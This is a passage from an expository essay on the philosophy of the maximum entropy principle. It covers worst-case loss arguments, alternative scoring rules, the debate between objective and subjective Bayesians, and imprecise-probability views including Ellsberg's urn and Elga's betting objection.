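The even distribution is a legal announcement, although its mean is wrong. Doyle at first allowed only announcements that fit the constraints, but dropped this restriction after a conversation with Roger Rosenkrantz. The restriction makes no difference here, because the best announcement fits the constraint anyway. But if we know only that the mean is either 1.7 or 2.3, the safest announcement is the even distribution, whose mean of 2 contradicts that information. When some mixtures of permitted distributions are not themselves permitted, as in this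 case, the safest announcement may not be the permitted distribution with the greatest entropy, and may not fit the information.

Logarithmic loss is the actual loss in some activities. Suppose a gambler bets all their money each round, split between the three values, and a winning stake returns three times its amount. Each round multiplies their money by three times the share they put on the winner, so its long-run growth rate is log 3 minus the expected logarithmic loss. With the MaxEnt shares, the money grows by about 7 percent a round whichever permitted distribution is true, while with the midpoint shares it grows by between 0.5 and 15 percent, depending on which one is true. Data compression has the same structure, because the best code for a distribution q uses about −log q_i units of length for outcome i.

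Grünwald extended the game to long series of predictions. For series whose average meets the constraint, MaxEnt has the smallest worst-case loss per prediction. With one or two constrained averages, it is also best on total loss. With three or more, some distributions consistently beat it on total loss, though the difference per prediction is negligible.

### When the penalty is different

MaxEnt's guarantee depends on using logarithmic loss. Grünwald and Dawid showed that every decision problem has its own entropy, the smallest expected loss available to someone who knows the true distribution. Under broad conditions, a decision-maker can guard against the worst case by finding the permitted distribution with the greatest entropy of this kind and acting as if it were true, with some randomising if several actions tie.

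Squared-error loss is the sum of the squared differences between the announced probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. The corresponding entropy is 1 − Σ p_i², so someone who faces this loss should announce the least-squares answer, (0.183, 0.333, 0.483). Its expected loss is 0.622 whichever permitted distribution is true, while MaxEnt's can reach 0.648. Jaynes's complaint that least squares sometimes gives a possible value zero probability is also weaker here, because squared-error loss can't exceed 2.

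Now suppose we have to guess the value, and all that matters is whether we are right. Someone who believes the MaxEnt distribution will always say 3, and will be right between 30 and 65 percent of the time, depending on the true distribution. A cautious person should instead say 3 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. They will be right 43 percent of the time whichever permitted distribution is true, and no other strategy guarantees as much.

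Or suppose somebody offers us a ticket for $25 that pays $100 if the value is 2. By MaxEnt the ticket is worth $31.04, so we should buy it. But the value 2 could be impossible given the information we have, in which case we would lose the $25. A cautious person who guards against the worst case in dollars would therefore refuse the ticket at any price above zero.

Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, argue for a logarithmic loss when we don't know what is at stake. They assume that fully believing a truth brings no loss, that the loss grows as belief in the truth weakens, that it depends only on the degree of that belief, and that losses add when two unrelated statements are both true. If f(x) is the loss for a truth believed to degree x, then f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and only a positive multiple of −log x meets all these conditions.

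Additivity for unrelated things also singled out the logarithm in Shannon's derivation and in Shore and Johnson's. It is easier to accept here because it applies only to statements we already treat as independent. The doubtful assumption is that the probabilities we gave to the other values don't matter. If two people give 3 the same probability, but one puts most of the rest on 2 and the other puts it on 1, logarithmic loss scores them the same when the value turns out to be 3. Yet the first person came closer, and in many practical problems a smaller error does less harm.

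Landes and Williamson offer logarithmic loss only as a default, and say that someone who knows the real loss should arguably guard against the worst case for that loss instead. This makes the argument less useful to someone who must act, because a person facing a particular decision usually knows something about what is at stake. The argument suits someone who has to state probabilities before knowing how people will use them, such as a forecaster writing for the public.

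### Does the evidence fix one rational belief?

Objective Bayesians hold that evidence, together with the language we use to describe the possibilities, largely or entirely determines how strongly we should believe things. Williamson's version requires that strengths of belief obey the laws of probability, fit what we know about physical chances, and otherwise be no more extreme than the evidence demands. Philosophers usually defend the three requirements separately. Someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability can accept bets that guarantee a loss, someone who ignores known chances will lose in the long run, and someone with needlessly extreme beliefs risks a larger worst-case loss.

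Landes and Williamson derived three requirements from worst-case loss alone: strengths of belief should be probabilities, fit the evidence and maximise a generalised entropy. They applied a logarithmic loss to every statement a person can express, including "the value is 1 or 2" as well as "the value is 1". The beliefs with the smallest worst-case loss then meet all three requirements.

This generalised entropy depends on how much weight we give to each way of dividing up the possibilities, whereas Shannon entropy counts only the finest division. In one of Landes and Williamson's examples, a quantity from 1 to 4 has a mean of 1.7. If every statement has the same weight, the value 1 gets a probability of 0.519. Adding an unrelated yes-or-no statement to the language lowers this to 0.502, while the MaxEnt probability stays at about 0.549. They think this stability is a compelling reason to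 prefer MaxEnt, but they conclude only that its answer is permissible and natural. Other distributions with nearly as good a worst case are rational too.

Subjective Bayesians agree that beliefs should be probabilities, and often that they should fit known chances, but they let people differ within those limits. In the three-value problem, one person may adopt (0.25, 0.20, 0.55) and another (0.05, 0.60, 0.35). Both distributions have a mean of 2.3, so on this view both people have used the information correctly.

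An objective Bayesian can fairly object that these two people would value the $100 ticket at $20 and $60, although they have the same information. A dealer could pay the first person $25 for a promise of $100 if the value is 2, sell the same promise to the second for $55, and keep $30 whatever happens. Subjective Bayesians usually expect shared evidence to bring people's opinions together over time, but that does not help when the quantity occurs only once and somebody must decide beforehand.

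The subjective Bayesian's best reply is that the worst-case argument ignores everything else a person believes. Suppose someone with long experience of such quantities suspects that the truth is about (0.25, 0.20, 0.55). If they are right, announcing that distribution gives an average log loss of 0.997, compared with 1.030 for MaxEnt. Trusting their judgement risks a larger loss if it is wrong, but it's hard to see why that makes them irrational. An objective Bayesian can answer that experience is evidence and belongs in the constraints. But people often can't turn what they have learned into an expected value, and Jaynes recognised that some evidence isn't "testable", meaning that it can't be stated as a constraint on the distribution.

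### Keeping the whole set

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley rejected the assumption, common to both kinds of Bayesian, that a rational person always needs a single distribution. Levi held that on some evidence a precise judgement would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", in a passage quoted in Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. On this view, someone who knows only that the mean is 2.3 should keep every distribution that fits, so their probability for the value 2 is the whole range from 0 to 0.7.

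The set contains more information than the range of probabilities for each value. The value 1 can have any probability from 0 to 0.35, and the value 3 any from 0.30 to 0.65. These ranges overlap, but in every distribution in the set 3 is more probable than 1 by exactly 0.3. The person can be sure that 3 is a better bet than 1, but not whether 2 is better or worse than either.

A set of distributions can also show how much evidence supports a belief. Suppose we have three three-sided dice. We have thrown the first thousands of times and found it fair, we know only that the second has a mean of 2, and we know nothing about the third. MaxEnt gives every side of every die 1/3. With sets, we would use a single distribution for the first die, a range of distributions for the second, and every possible distribution for the third. A defender of MaxEnt may say that assigning equal probabilities is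 how to suspend judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) replies that this appeals only to someone already committed to expressing beliefs as one distribution.

Many people's choices fit the set view better. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known experiment, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. MaxEnt gives each colour 1/3, so a bet on red should be worth the same as a bet on blue. Many people prefer red, but they also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single distribution explains both choices, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. This doesn't prove that the choices are rational, since people might choose the same way if they suspect that whoever offers a bet has an advantage.

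The set view has most trouble with decisions. At $31, buying the ticket on 2 has an expected result anywhere between a loss of $31 and a gain of $39, so the set doesn't determine whether to buy. Elga developed this into an objection using a pair of bets. Suppose we know nothing about how a coin is weighted. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. Taking both wins $5 whatever happens. But each bet alone could have an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so a person offered one after the other seems free to refuse both and miss a certain profit. Someone with a single probability for heads would always want at least one of the bets.

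Other philosophers found a decision rule for sets of probabilities that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. The rule has odd consequences in other problems, however. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) argues that such sequences of choices in fact support the claims behind imprecise beliefs. The objection is weaker than it first looked, but someone who keeps the set still needs a further rule for choosing, and defenders of sets disagree about what it should be.

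The other serious problem is that evidence can't narrow a set of distributions that is too wide. Suppose our probability for a hypothesis can be anything from 0 to 1, and we then observe something nine times as probable if the hypothesis is true. A starting probability of 0.5 becomes 0.9 and one of 0.01 becomes 0.083, but 0 and 1 don't move, so the range is still 0 to 1. Walley accepted this as the natural result of starting with complete ignorance, and recommended slightly narrower sets. That works, but we then have to decide which distributions to leave out, and we were using a set to avoid that kind of choice.

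Supporters of sets of probabilities can't easily borrow the defence from logarithmic loss either. That loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a person who knows the true distribution always does best to announce it. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) used a theorem that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities, and concluded that Joyce can't combine sets with the principle that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational.

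A compromise is to believe the whole set of distributions but act on the MaxEnt one. The economist John Maynard Keynes took a similar view of distant events such as the price of copper in twenty years. "We simply do not know", he wrote, but we have to act as if we had calculated the probabilities. Landes and Williamson point out that their result also applies here, so the distribution used for decisions would be the one an objective Bayesian believes. This compromise seems the most defensible use of the caution argument, because it doesn't treat 0.310 as something the evidence has shown. But if we treat the distribution as a tool for decisions, we have even less reason to use logarithmic loss when we know the actual stakes.

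### Caution is a choice too

The information gives us no reason to prepare for the worst. In Doyle's game, God chooses the truth to hurt us, but a die or a crystal isn't affected by what we announce. If we considered every permitted truth equally likely, the midpoint would have a lower average loss than MaxEnt, 1.026 against 1.030. The difference is tiny here, but it isn't a mistake to prefer a good average to a good worst case. Grünwald and Dawid took no side on whether to use MaxEnt, and warned that all worst-case methods have problems.

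A cautious person must still decide what counts as the worst case. Some true distributions lead to a large loss for everyone, because the outcome is hard to predict even for somebody who knows the distribution. We might therefore care only about the extra loss from not knowing it, which is D(r‖q) if r is the true distribution and q is the one we announced. Grünwald and Dawid consider this the more natural target in many statistical problems. In the three-value problem, MaxEnt's extra loss can reach 0.419, when the true distribution is (0, 0.7, 0.3). Announcing about (0.19, 0.32, 0.49) limits the extra loss to 0.399.

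MaxEnt guards against every distribution with a mean of 2.3, but not against the mean being something else. If the true mean is 2, the MaxEnt distribution for 2.3 has an average log loss of 1.170, while the even distribution's loss is 1.099 whatever the true mean. MaxEnt does better than the even distribution only if the true mean is above about 2.15, so someone who estimated 2.3 from a handful of observations may be safer ignoring it.
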